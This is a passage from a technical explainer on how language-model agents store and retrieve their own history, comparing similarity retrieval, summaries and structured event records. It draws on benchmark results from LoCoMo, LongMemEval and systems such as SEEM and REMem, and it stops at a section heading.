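# How language-model agents should store and use their own history: structured event memory, text retrieval and summaries compared

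## What is an agent's history, and in what ways can it be remembered?

Agent memory is the part of an AI agent that stores what the agent did and saw and brings some of it back later. These agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search, a command or a file edit, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as text that the model uses to write its next action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes language agents from bare models by this feedback loop.

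An agent that works for hundreds of steps soon needs information from earlier ones. It may have to report which fix it already tried, or restore a file to the state it found it in. But the model keeps nothing between calls, so its only record of the past is the text that the surrounding program gives it. The program therefore has to choose which parts of the past to include and in what form, and researchers disagree about how best to do this.

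### Trajectories, tokens and the context window

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's observations, actions and tool outputs. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, a memory test built on agent logs, write it as $h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$, where $x$ is the task instruction, $a_i$ the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ the observation that came back. Here is an invented stretch of one, from a coding agent at work on a program that exports invoices:

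```
step 212  action  run tests/test_export.py
          output  14 passed, 1 failed
                  KeyError: 'currency' (export.py, line 88)
step 213  action  open config/defaults.json
          output  {"locale": "en_GB", "retries": 3}
step 214  action  edit config/defaults.json: add "currency": "GBP"
          output  saved
step 215  action  run tests/test_export.py
          output  15 passed
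```

Real tool outputs are often pages long. Suppose the agent changes the same file again at step 340, and at step 600 its user asks what the file contained before the agent first changed it. Only step 213 shows that version in full.

*Data Management for Agentic Memory* (Li, Tian and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes the trajectory from the conversation, which consists of the messages between the agent and its user. Either one is a raw log if a program keeps it word for word, with nothing extracted or summarised.

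A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit is its context window, and the instructions, history and question must all fit within it. Zhao and colleagues put the effective window of GPT 5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, at approximately 400,000 tokens, which an agent averaging 1,000 tokens a step would fill in 400 steps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a dilution of attention even within the window. As more text goes in, the model picks out any single piece less reliably, and it does so least reliably for passages in the middle of a long input.

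### Build, Retrieve and the reader

Zhao and colleagues divide all memory systems, however different their designs, into two stages. Build turns the history $h_t$ into a store $m_t$. Retrieve takes the store and a question $q_t$ and returns evidence, $c_t = \text{Retrieve}(m_t, q_t)$. A model or program called the reader then uses the question and the evidence to write the answer. The term "reader" comes from research on question answering, and Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in the same sense in *S3Mem*, an event-based memory system. In a working agent, the reader is usually the agent's own model, and its answer may be the next action.

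The scheme helps locate errors. If Build dropped the contents of the file at step 213, no retrieval method can recover them. If Build kept them but Retrieve returned step 340 instead, the error is in selection. If Retrieve returned step 213 and the answer is still wrong, the error is in the reader. The parts also differ in how often they use compute. Build runs on every step, whether or not anyone asks about it, while Retrieve and the reader run once per question.

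*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a large survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), splits Build into the formation of new entries and a later stage, evolution, in which the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and deletes entries that are no longer useful.

### Five approaches

The simplest approach is to show the reader the whole history, or as much of it as fits. Build only appends and Retrieve returns everything. Researchers use this as the long-context baseline, whose score a memory system ought to beat. It loses nothing while the history fits, but the reader has to do all the searching.

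Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering from passages that a program fetches from a store and puts in the prompt. In its standard form the program cuts the text into chunks and fetches the $k$ chunks closest to the question, which is similarity retrieval. One way to measure closeness is with embeddings. A trained model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, and the program ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the question's. The older way is BM25, a keyword formula that needs no language model:

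$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ counts how often the question's word $w$ occurs in the chunk $d$, $|d|$ is the chunk's length, $L$ is the average length, and $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ make each further repetition of a word add less to the score and lower the scores of long chunks. BM25 will find "defaults.json" if the question contains that exact name, while embeddings can also match it to "the settings file". *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary and merges their rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by its position in both.

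"Plain RAG" baselines differ between papers, though. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) compares its system with a RAG version that uses chunks of 4,096 tokens, while other papers use much shorter chunks and retrieve more of them. Poor results for RAG may be due to settings like these.

A third approach is to have a model summarize older steps, which the program then replaces with the summary. Practitioners call this compaction when the purpose is to free space in the context window. The steps above might become "fixed the failing export test by adding a default currency", which is true and would be enough for most later purposes, but omits what the file looked like before.

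Event units keep more of the detail, in a fixed form. In Build, a model rewrites each step or episode as a record with named fields. In *Structured Episodic Event Memory* (2026), the fields are participants, action, time, location, cause and manner, plus a short summary and a provenance pointer, which links to the passage the record came from. Step 214 would read roughly: time, step 214; action, edit; object, config/defaults.json; change of state, "currency" from absent to "GBP"; pointer, the lines in the raw log. Retrieve can then look for the earliest change to a given object, which a ranking by similarity can't express. But a model has to write all these records in advance, and it can make mistakes.

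Agentic search leaves the raw log unchanged and searches it when a question arrives. The model uses search tools to issue its own queries, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to answer. Systems often combine approaches; *Agent Zero Memory*, for instance, builds a structured store, then lets the reader model choose filters for time, source and speaker and open the raw sources when needed.

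### Where the term "episodic memory" comes from

Papers on event units often describe them as episodic memory, a term from psychology. Endel Tulving proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, quote his definition from that year, in which episodic memory stores "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them in time and space. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, without any record of when or how a person acquired it. For example, knowing what a "retries" setting does is semantic memory, while remembering that it was set to 3 when one opened the file is episodic memory. In 1987 Tulving called the distinction "not at all original" and recalled that the obvious name, "event memory", already had another use. He adapted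 "episodic" from a philosopher's phrase, "nonepisodic memory".

Artificial agents used this idea well before they used language models. Nuxoll and Laird (2004) added an episodic memory to Soar, a rule-based architecture for general agents, and *Enhancing intelligent agents with episodic memory* (Nuxoll and Laird, 2012) describes a fuller version. Each time the agent acts, the program records a snapshot of its working memory, including what it senses, its goals and the action it has chosen. Little changes between actions, so the program stores only the differences. To remember, the agent builds a partial description of an episode, called a cue, and the program looks for an episode that fits. This is already Build and Retrieve over event records, though in a small game world where the fields were already defined.

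Sumers and colleagues applied Soar's division of long-term memory to language agents, separating episodic memory (experiences), semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (skills and rules). Their framework has become the usual reference. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes it for separating episodic from semantic memory but updating both by the same rules. The paper argues that newer evidence should replace a fact, while an experience should fade unless it becomes a habit.

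Agent research borrows only part of what psychologists now mean by episodic memory. Tulving's later definition, in *Episodic Memory*, includes the self, subjective time and a conscious sense of reliving one's past. Nuxoll and Laird reduce this to an engineering requirement that the agent not confuse a retrieved memory with what it currently senses. Psychologists have also moved away from the early view of episodic memory as a more or less faithful record, and many now describe it as a reconstruction of the gist. A raw log records events more faithfully than human memory does, so the analogy can't show which form of storage suits an agent.

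### A record is not a library

Early RAG systems retrieved documents that people had written, such as web pages and knowledge bases. Developers only later applied the same methods to an agent's own history, as *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) recounts, and doing so changes several things.

An agent's log repeats itself more than a library, whose documents are mostly distinct. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's history as a coherent stream in which many spans are near duplicates, so a search for the closest passages can return the same thing several times. The invoice agent, for example, may run one test file forty times with almost identical output. Time also matters more in a log. If two encyclopaedia articles disagree, one of them is probably wrong, but two steps that show different contents for defaults.json can both be right, because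 the file may have changed between them.

The text in an agent's history also differs from chat. Zhao and colleagues point out that trajectories are full of JSON, tables and code, that they contain little of the small talk a chat summary can safely drop, and that each action constrains what the agent can observe next. The agent also writes the store it retrieves from, and Du warns that one bad entry can pollute that store for many steps, since the agent acts on what it retrieves and then stores the consequences.

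### Two conversation tests and how researchers score them

Much of the evidence on memory systems nevertheless comes from conversations, and mainly from two tests. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced one of them, LoCoMo, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave pairs of language-model agents personas and timelines of life events, had them chat over as many as 32 sessions, and had people check and correct the conversations. Some questions require information from one session (single-hop), and others require several sessions (multi-hop), reasoning about time, or outside knowledge. Adversarial questions are designed to elicit an answer that the conversation does not support.

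The length of a LoCoMo history depends on the version. Many papers give about 9,000 tokens, an earlier figure that is still on the project page, while the published paper gives 16,000. *AMA* (2026), a memory system and not the AMA-Bench test, describes the version researchers now run, which has 10 conversations of about 16,600 tokens each and 1,540 questions, 841 of them single-hop. At any of these lengths, a history is short next to a current context window. The full set has 1,986 questions. Like most papers, *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves out the 446 adversarial ones, but Su and colleagues score them all, so overall LoCoMo scores from two papers may not cover the same questions.

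*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a longer test, with 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The evidence for each question is in up to six sessions, placed among unrelated ones. The sessions total about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the large one. Users reveal the evidence indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing that they have bought a car. The questions cover single facts, facts spread over several sessions, dates, and changes in the user's circumstances. Thirty of them rest on a false premise, and the correct response to these is "I don't know".

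In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 87% of questions correctly when it saw only the sessions containing the evidence and 61% when it saw the whole 115,000-token history. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) objects that such histories now fit in modern context windows, so the test measures the window more than memory. This is partly fair, but the histories also fit in GPT-4o's window in 2024, and the model still scored 26 points lower with the full history.

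Scoring brings its own trouble. Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to the answer key, which is too strict for free text. F1, the original LoCoMo measure, gives credit for shared words: with precision $P$ the share of the answer's words that occur in the key, and recall $R$ the share of the key's words that occur in the answer, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. If the key is "7 May 2023", the correct answer "seventh of May" scores 0.33 and the wrong answer "7 June 2023" scores 0.67. (BLEU, which many papers report beside F1, also counts overlapping words and has the same weakness.)

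Most recent work asks another language model to grade each answer as right or wrong. Wu and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time, but they measured this only on their own prompts and questions. On LoCoMo, penfieldlabs found that the model judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. They also counted errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers (6.4%). A lead of two or three points on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

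The last measure is token use. Su and colleagues report accuracy alongside evidence tokens, the amount of retrieved history the reader receives for one question. Hu, Zhu and colleagues instead count all the tokens used per query, about 18,500 when the reader gets a full LoCoMo history. Neither count includes the tokens a model uses to write the store, which can be the larger number for summaries and event units.

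## Why can text that resembles the question be the wrong evidence?

Similarity retrieval works when the answer is in a passage that resembles the question, but in an agent's log it is often somewhere else. Here is an invented log of ten steps from an agent in a simulated laboratory:

```
step 1    corridor
step 2    lab bench
step 3    takes flask
step 4    goes to sink
step 5    fills flask
step 6    returns to lab bench
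step 7    heats flask
step 8    goes to storeroom
step 9    takes thermometer
step 10   returns to lab bench
```

The question is "Where was the agent two steps after its second visit to the lab bench?" The agent was at the bench at steps 2, 6 and 10, so the answer is its location at step 8, the storeroom. A search for the three steps whose text is most similar to the question returns 2, 6 and 10, the only ones that contain the words "lab bench", and misses step 8.

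Retrieving a few more steps doesn't reliably help. Step 8 shares no distinctive word with the question, so its BM25 score is zero, the same as that of six other steps. Going from three results to five would add two of those seven more or less at random, and only a search that returns all ten steps is sure to include step 8. Embeddings might do slightly better, since "goes to storeroom" is about a place, but so is "goes to sink". Longer chunks would solve this toy case, because a chunk of steps 6 to 10 contains both the second visit and the answer. But real steps are much longer, and at 1,000 tokens a step, even a 4,096-token chunk covers only four of them.

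Steps 2, 6 and 10 are all relevant because they are about the thing the question mentions, but they are not enough to answer it. The evidence chain, the smallest set of steps that together settle the question, is 2, 6 and 8. Step 2 makes step 6 the second visit, and step 8 gives the place. (Strictly, "second" also requires that no other visit came before step 6, which no single step can show.) A similarity score rates one passage at a time, so it does not measure whether a set of passages is sufficient. Su and colleagues, who use a question of the same form, call the result "locally relevant but chain-incomplete". If each event were stored with its step number and place as fields, a program could find the second visit and count forward two steps, which is roughly what their anchor search does.

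### Which questions suffer

| Kind of question | Example from the lab log | Steps that settle it | Steps that share its key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stated once | When did the agent take the thermometer? | 9 | 9 |
| Repeated event | What did the agent do on its second visit to the lab bench? | 2, 6, 7 | 2, 6, 10 |
| Time offset | Where was it two steps after that visit? | 2, 6, 8 | 2, 6, 10 |
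| Change of state | What state is the flask in after step 7? | 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Count | How many times did the agent visit the lab bench? | 2, 6, 10, and no others | 2, 6, 10 |
| Cause | Why did the agent go to the storeroom? | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

Similarity works very well for the thermometer question, and many practical questions are like it. For example, an agent can check whether it has seen an error message before by searching for the message.

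Embeddings can strongly favor text that shares literal words with the query. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested this on 336 recorded trajectories from ALFWorld, a simulated household. Each of 118 queries was a task instruction, and a hit meant that the first result showed the same type of task, such as heating something and putting it away. The best embedding model scored 75.4%, against 16.9% for chance. Its score fell to 17.8% (chance 15.3%) when a hit also required a different object, and to 11.0% (chance 14.1%) when the receptacle had to differ too. The below-chance score is less bad than it sounds, because trajectories with the same object stayed in the pool and now counted as misses. The difference between the first two scores shows that roughly 58% of first places went to trajectories with the same task type and the same object, which make up less than 2%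 of the collection.

Changes of state cause a different problem, because the misleading passage, like an old version of defaults.json, may be true of an earlier state. *A-TMA* (2026), a memory system for changing facts, keeps old facts because they can still answer questions about the past. For example, "the flask is empty" may be the right answer about step 4 but the wrong one about step 7. *SAGE* (2026), a graph-based memory, includes a case in which a question asks for a person's latest health status. The store had a record of the change from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search left it out of the top ten results and ranked an older change, from "Good" to "Excellent", fourth. The model gave the outdated answer.

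Finding the newest record may not be enough either. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, evidence selected by BM25. Accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although every retrieved set contained the newest statement. In a more controlled test, they showed the model four statements. Replacing an unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6%. The larger Qwen3-14B fell only to 87.8%, so part of the drop is a weakness of small models.

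Some of the wrong evidence originates in Build. LightMem was the strongest memory system tested in *STALE* (2026). When a new fact arrived, in 60.5% of cases LightMem's top three matches included the old entry that the fact replaced, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. When it missed one, both versions stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

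The table overstates how well similarity search handles counts. A top-three search finds all the visits only because there are three, and a fourth would make the answer wrong without any warning. The obvious fix is to retrieve more results, which *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) tried on several RAG systems. The systems found many more of the relevant chunks, but their answers did not become reliably more accurate, and one system eventually got worse. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) includes extremes and rankings among the questions whose evidence is scattered over a whole collection.

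Causes are hard to find by text similarity because logs rarely state them. For example, an agent went to the storeroom for a thermometer, presumably to measure the temperature of the flask it had just heated. The steps that suggest this reason don't contain "storeroom" or "because", so a search for text resembling the question may miss them.

### Why not show the reader everything?

An agent with a history of only ten steps should read all of it. Doing the same with a long history is a problem partly because of cost. If a history has 400 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the model must read 400,000 tokens for every question, 200 times as many as in a selection of 2,000 tokens. An agent that reads its whole history so far at each of those 400 steps reads about 80 million tokens. Providers reduce the cost with caching, where they reuse the computation for text they have already processed and charge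 less for it. CodingFleet's *claude fable 5 complete review* lists a 90% discount on cached input for that model, which would still leave the full history costing about 20 times as much as the selection.

Long inputs also slow text generation. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), tokens late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much to generate as early ones on leading open-weight models, though flat retail prices don't reflect the difference.

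The other objection is accuracy, but models' weakness with passages in the middle of a long input has eased a great deal. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which had the answer, and moved that document through five positions. For GPT-5.2 in English, the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5 in earlier work. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at either end, but its position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

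This test is easy, however, because twenty documents are far shorter than an agent's history and the 19 others were random and irrelevant. A log has many passages that look almost like the right one, and results in that setting are much less reassuring.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the way a model reads. At each token it writes, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the text before it, and the share that goes to the evidence is

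$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ measures how well the evidence matches what the model is looking for and the $s_j$ do the same for everything else. Thousands of unrelated tokens have low scores and barely change the sum, but a few near-copies of the evidence can take most of the weight.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five small open models by hiding a line such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one model still answered 96% or more of the questions correctly. When the filler consisted of similar lines about other codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

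Part of that collapse comes from the test's design, because nothing in the text marks which of two codes for the river is right, and even a perfect reader would have to guess. In shorter contexts without a contradictory line, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, even with similar lines about other things. This suggests that three records of "lab bench" in an agent's history do little harm if each has its step number, but a great deal of harm if the store has dropped those numbers.

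Stronger models also struggle with near-matches. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave leading models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for the one run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort found it 97% of the time. When they scattered eight decoys through the list, each a sorted run with two words swapped, its score fell to 1%. When they moved the same decoys next to the target, its score rose to 98%. GPT-5.4 scored 62%, 0% and 70% in the same three conditions.

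The scattered decoys lowered scores less in lists taken from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49%. Many failures came from running out of the 16,000 tokens allowed for the answer. Still, the recovery is notable because a retrieval program can gather the similar candidates in one place.

The MRCR test is closer to the lab-bench question. A long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. With eight such requests and nearly a million tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, reports scores of 76% for Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, but the spread shows that the size of a context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it.

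In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier values of a fact interfered with recall of later values more than later values interfered with recall of earlier ones. This was true of all 39 models tested, and more than 97% of the wrong answers came without any sign of uncertainty.

Counting also remains hard. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the best model, given 128,000 tokens of documents, scored 92.3% on questions about one document and 75.5% on questions that combined several. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models score near the maximum on RULER, a standard long-context test, but not on OOLONG, which asks for totals over many small items.

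So showing everything guarantees that the evidence is present, but the questions that remain difficult are largely the ones similarity search handles badly.

### How much evidence does similarity search miss?

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MemCoRe*, measured this on LoCoMo, the conversation test, using A-MEM, an existing system that writes a linked note for every turn of a conversation. A-MEM produced 5,882 notes. For each question, including the adversarial ones, they retrieved the 20 notes closest to it by cosine similarity and checked them against the turns that LoCoMo marks as evidence. The search found 53.8% of the evidence notes, although nearly all the information was in the store.

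Near-duplicates took up some of the room, and 28.2% of pairs among the retrieved notes had a similarity above 0.8. Recall was lowest on multi-hop questions and on open-domain questions, which also need outside knowledge. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B received the right notes mixed with random others from the same conversation. Its answers got worse as the share of right notes fell from 100% to 50% and then 10%, most steeply on the question types with the lowest recall.

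Their own system, MemCoRe, tries to remove duplicates without losing evidence. In the notation of information theory, they want a store $M$ that makes

$$I(X;M) - \beta\, I(M,Q;T)$$

small, where $X$ is the history, $Q$ the question, $T$ the evidence it needs and $I$ the information that two things share. In words, the store should keep little of the history but enough for a question to lead to its evidence. Nobody can compute these quantities for ordinary text, so a language model makes the judgement instead. It rates how strongly each new note connects to similar old ones, from 0 to 1. At 0.7 or above the program merges the two notes, from 0.5 to 0.7 it keeps both and links them, and below 0.5 it adds the new note on its own. Contradictory notes get a link that records the conflict. Merged notes keep the original wording of both.

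MemCoRe places keywords above its notes and topic groups above the keywords. It searches both levels, combines the rankings and follows links to neighbouring notes. A model then judges whether the evidence is enough to answer the question and, if it isn't, writes another query, for up to three rounds. This loop matters more than the rest of the retrieval design. MemCoRe found 62.2% of the evidence with it and 46.3% without it, while A-MEM found 53.8%. The comparison with A-MEM's single search is not quite equal, because the loop can add notes beyond the first 20. Consolidating notes also matters, since a version that only appended them found 42.1%.

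The answers improved less evenly. With Qwen3-8B, MemCoRe's average F1 was 38.6, against 32.8 for A-MEM. With GPT-4o it was 44.4, against 44.1 for a baseline that puts the conversation in the prompt, a difference that Zhang and colleagues concede may not be significant. The gap was much larger on questions about time, where MemCoRe scored 39.8 and the baseline 9.1. All these results come from one test of short conversations, and building the store takes a model call for each pair of notes it compares.

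Merging similar notes also suits a conversation better than a log. If two people mention the same holiday twice, one note is enough. But steps 6 and 10 of the lab log have the same words, and a system that treats them as duplicates would put two visits into one note. MemCoRe's notes have the original text, a cleaned-up restatement, an embedding and keywords, but no field for when something happened, so even with a perfect search the reader could not tell which visit was the second.

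## How is a history written as events?

Unlike MemCoRe's notes, an event unit has a time field. To write one, a system cuts the log into segments, fills in the fields, links the record to others, and stores a pointer to the source passage. Most systems use a language model for the first three steps. They differ mainly in how much freedom they give that model and how much of the original text they keep.

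### Filling in the fields

Su and colleagues write S3Mem's records one step, or one short stretch of steps, at a time. In the first version of their paper, each record has eight fields. They are the step number, the action, the main objects, the kind of event, the relations between things, the state of things (or what the agent is carrying), the place, and a short summary of the raw text. Steps 6 to 8 of the lab log might come out like this:

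| Field | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Action | go to lab bench | heat flask | go to storeroom |
| Objects | lab bench | flask | storeroom |
| Event | visit | heating | visit |
| Relations | agent at lab bench | flask at lab bench | agent in storeroom |
| State | flask full | flask full and hot | flask full and hot |
| Place | lab bench | lab bench | storeroom |
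| Summary | returns to lab bench | heats flask | goes to storeroom |

Some of this has to come from earlier steps. Step 7 reads "heats flask" and doesn't name a place, so the writer has to carry forward "lab bench" from step 6 and "full" from step 5. A writer that received one step at a time would have to leave both blank. These carried-over details are most of what the records add to the log, and they are also where mistakes get in. For example, the log doesn't show whether the agent took the flask to the storeroom, so "flask at lab bench" would be a reasonable entry for step 8 but still a guess.

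A program may also need more than one field to answer a question. The agent is at the lab bench in steps 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10, so counting records by place alone would give five visits instead of three. The program has to check the event field as well. In S3Mem's own tests, full records did better than versions that kept only the events or only the objects.

In this first version, the schema depends on the environment. Records for Crafter, a grid-based survival game, emphasise nearby objects, spatial relations and inventory. Records for Jericho, a collection of text adventures, emphasise rooms and the status of doors and objects. This works when someone knows in advance what kinds of events can occur, which is true of a game but less so of a coding agent or an assistant with a browser.

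The revised paper uses one schema for every kind of history, including conversations and images. Step 7 would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "time": "step 7",
  "event": "agent heats the flask",
  "objects": ["flask"],
  "location_source": "lab bench",
  "state_delta": "flask: full -> full and hot",
  "relations": ["after step 6", "same flask as step 5"],
  "provenance": "laboratory run, action log",
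  "raw_pointer": "log, line 7"
}
```

The last two fields are new. One holds information about the source that a reader would need to check the record, and the other points to the original entry. To make room for them, the revision combines the action, the kind of event and the summary into a single description. Without a separate label such as "visit", a program that counts visits depends on the writer's wording, and it has to recognize "returns to lab bench" and "walks back to the bench" as the same kind of event.

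The revision also replaces the first version's snapshot with a record of the state before and after an event. A snapshot gives the flask's condition at step 8 in one lookup. A change record shows directly when the flask became hot, but a program must go back to the last recorded change to find the flask's condition at step 8. In Soar, Nuxoll and Laird similarly stored only the differences between episodes.

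Su and colleagues instruct the writer, a language model with fixed weights, to preserve factual details, infer nothing unsupported and leave a field empty when information is missing. Under a strict reading of the second rule, the place field for step 7 would be empty, because that line doesn't mention a bench. A looser reading would let the writer fill it in, which makes the record more useful but less reliable. The writer also doesn't see the questions, so an accurate record, like an accurate summary, can still leave out a detail that a later question needs.

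### How much goes into one event

A step is a convenient unit because the program that runs the agent has already numbered it. Conversations and long tasks have no natural unit, so designers have to choose one.

In *Memory Matters More* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model finds the boundaries between events. The system, CompassMem, draws on event segmentation theory, a psychological account in which people divide continuous experience into events where the scene, the goal or the situation changes. CompassMem prompts the model to identify six to ten events per conversation session and to merge small ones aggressively, so that a decision, the action and its completion become one event. It stores each event with the span of text it covers, its time, a summary and the people involved.

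Applied to the lab log, this prompt might produce a single event such as "the agent heated a flask of water and fetched a thermometer". That event is a good answer to "what did the agent do in the lab?" but doesn't help with "two steps after its second visit" unless the reader goes back to the span. A reader can later split or count records only down to the size at which the writer made them.

Still, boundaries that follow the content seem to beat arbitrary ones. When Hu and colleagues replaced the events with fixed chunks of the same average size, about 100 tokens, scores on LoCoMo fell, most of all on multi-hop questions and questions about time. (They also tested removing the links between events, the topic groups and parts of the search, and each removal hurt.)

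### Merging records or keeping them apart

Merging similar records saves space and gathers scattered details, but in a log it can also combine two separate visits into one, as MemCoRe's merging would.

*Structured Episodic Event Memory*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes SEEM, a system that merges records of the same event. A model converts each conversation turn into a frame, which contains a summary and one or more events with six fields (who, what, when, where, why and how). The program then finds the most relevant earlier frame, and a model judges whether the two belong to the same event. If they do, another model call writes a combined frame, and the program gives it the pointers from both frames. In one LoCoMo conversation, 629 passages became 478 frames, of which 371 covered a single passage and the largest covered eight, so SEEM merges fairly cautiously.

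The paper prints one merged frame in full. Joanna asks Nate how long he has had "them", and Nate answers that it has been three years. SEEM combines the question and the answer and works out from the date of the chat, 23 January 2022, that Nate got them around January 2019. This helps with retrieval, since a search for 2019 would match neither turn. But the frame never identifies what Nate owns, although the prompt includes an instruction to replace pronouns with names. It also records the question and the answer as separate events, although the prompt excludes acts of speaking. Since this is the example chosen for the paper, the model probably follows the schema loosely elsewhere too.

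Alongside the frames, SEEM keeps a graph of facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and the time for which it holds. To answer a question, SEEM uses these facts to find a first set of passages, then collects the frames linked to them. It then adds the other passages that those frames point to, up to twice the original number. The paper calls this reverse provenance expansion. If Nate's answer matches the question, the search also retrieves Joanna's half of the exchange.

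With an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model as writer and reader, SEEM scored an F1 of 61.1 on LoCoMo. HippoRAG 2, which links facts and passages in a graph but has no event records, scored 58.3, and plain search with a strong embedding model scored 57.9. On LongMemEval, the three systems answered 65.0%, 60.6% and 58.4% of questions correctly. Removing the frames from SEEM lowered its LoCoMo score to 58.5, so they account for nearly all of its lead over HippoRAG 2 on that benchmark. Removing only the expansion, which follows the pointers, lowered the score to 60.2.

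The gains are uneven. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, SEEM got 70.5% right and HippoRAG 2 got 56.4%. On questions that combine several sessions, SEEM did worse, with 54.9% against 58.7%. The comparison with embedding search slightly favors SEEM, because the baseline gave the reader five messages while SEEM could give it ten passages plus frames and facts. SEEM's own F1 rose by 5.9% when the first search returned ten passages instead of three, so some of its lead over embedding search may come from giving the reader more text.

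*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and merges nothing. For each chat session, a model writes a list of gists, each describing a single event in one sentence. Each gist starts with the session's date, and the model converts phrases like "last week" into dates. The model then extracts facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, and can attach a point in time or a start and an end to each. A graph connects each gist to the people and things in the facts from the same passage. It also links any two gists with an embedding similarity of 0.8 or more, but keeps both, and it keeps facts that contradict each other.

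Keeping everything suits a log better. The three visits to the lab bench would remain three gists with three times, and a new state of the flask would not overwrite an old one. SEEM's merging prompt does require events at different times to stay separate, but unlike keeping everything, this safeguard depends on the writer having got the times right.

### What the REMem numbers measure

Shu and colleagues report gains of 3.4 points on questions about what happened and in what circumstances (recollection) and 13.4 points on questions about order, duration and counts (reasoning).

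The 3.4 points appear to be the difference in F1 on LoCoMo between REMem (42.4) and HippoRAG 2 (39.0). A model that read the whole conversation had a lower F1, 37.8. When a model judged the answers, however, reading the whole conversation scored 76.7 and REMem's best version scored 77.5, so the event store roughly matched the full history. That version of REMem used about 900 input tokens per question, compared with about 26,000 for reading everything.

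REMem's 13.4-point lead is over a long-context baseline, a model with all the facts in its prompt. On Test of Time, which tests reasoning about dates, REMem gave the exact answer to 93.1% of 2,800 questions, compared with 79.7% for the baseline. BM25, the best simple retrieval method, scored 80.8%.

REMem has two versions that use the same store. In one, the model calls search tools several times, and the tools can filter by time, follow links in the graph, sort and count. In the other, the program does a single embedding search. On Test of Time, the single-search version scored 72.5%, lower than both BM25 and reading everything. Most of the gain therefore depends on a procedure that uses the dates, since writing them into the records does little if the search then ranks by similarity.

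Test of Time is also an easy case for event extraction, because its histories are already lists of short facts about entities with anonymous labels. Counting the events in an interval was still difficult. REMem scored 71.4% on these questions, and the model with the full history in its prompt scored 76.3%. When GPT-5-chat, a stronger model, replaced GPT-4.1-mini, REMem reached 99.0% overall and the model with the full history reached 84.5%.

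In REMem's ablations, removing the sentences (gists) hurt more than removing the triples (facts). On LoCoMo, the judge score fell from 76.2 to 48.9 without the gists and to 74.1 without the facts. On Complex-TR, a set of questions about time that need several steps of reasoning, it fell from 89.6 to 80.9 and 87.2 respectively. A sentence such as "the agent heated the full flask at the bench" keeps action, object, state and place together, whereas triples split them across several entries. S3Mem's records and SEEM's frames also keep these details together, in fields. So keeping the circumstances of one event together probably matters more than whether they are stored in fields.

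### Links that carry a reason

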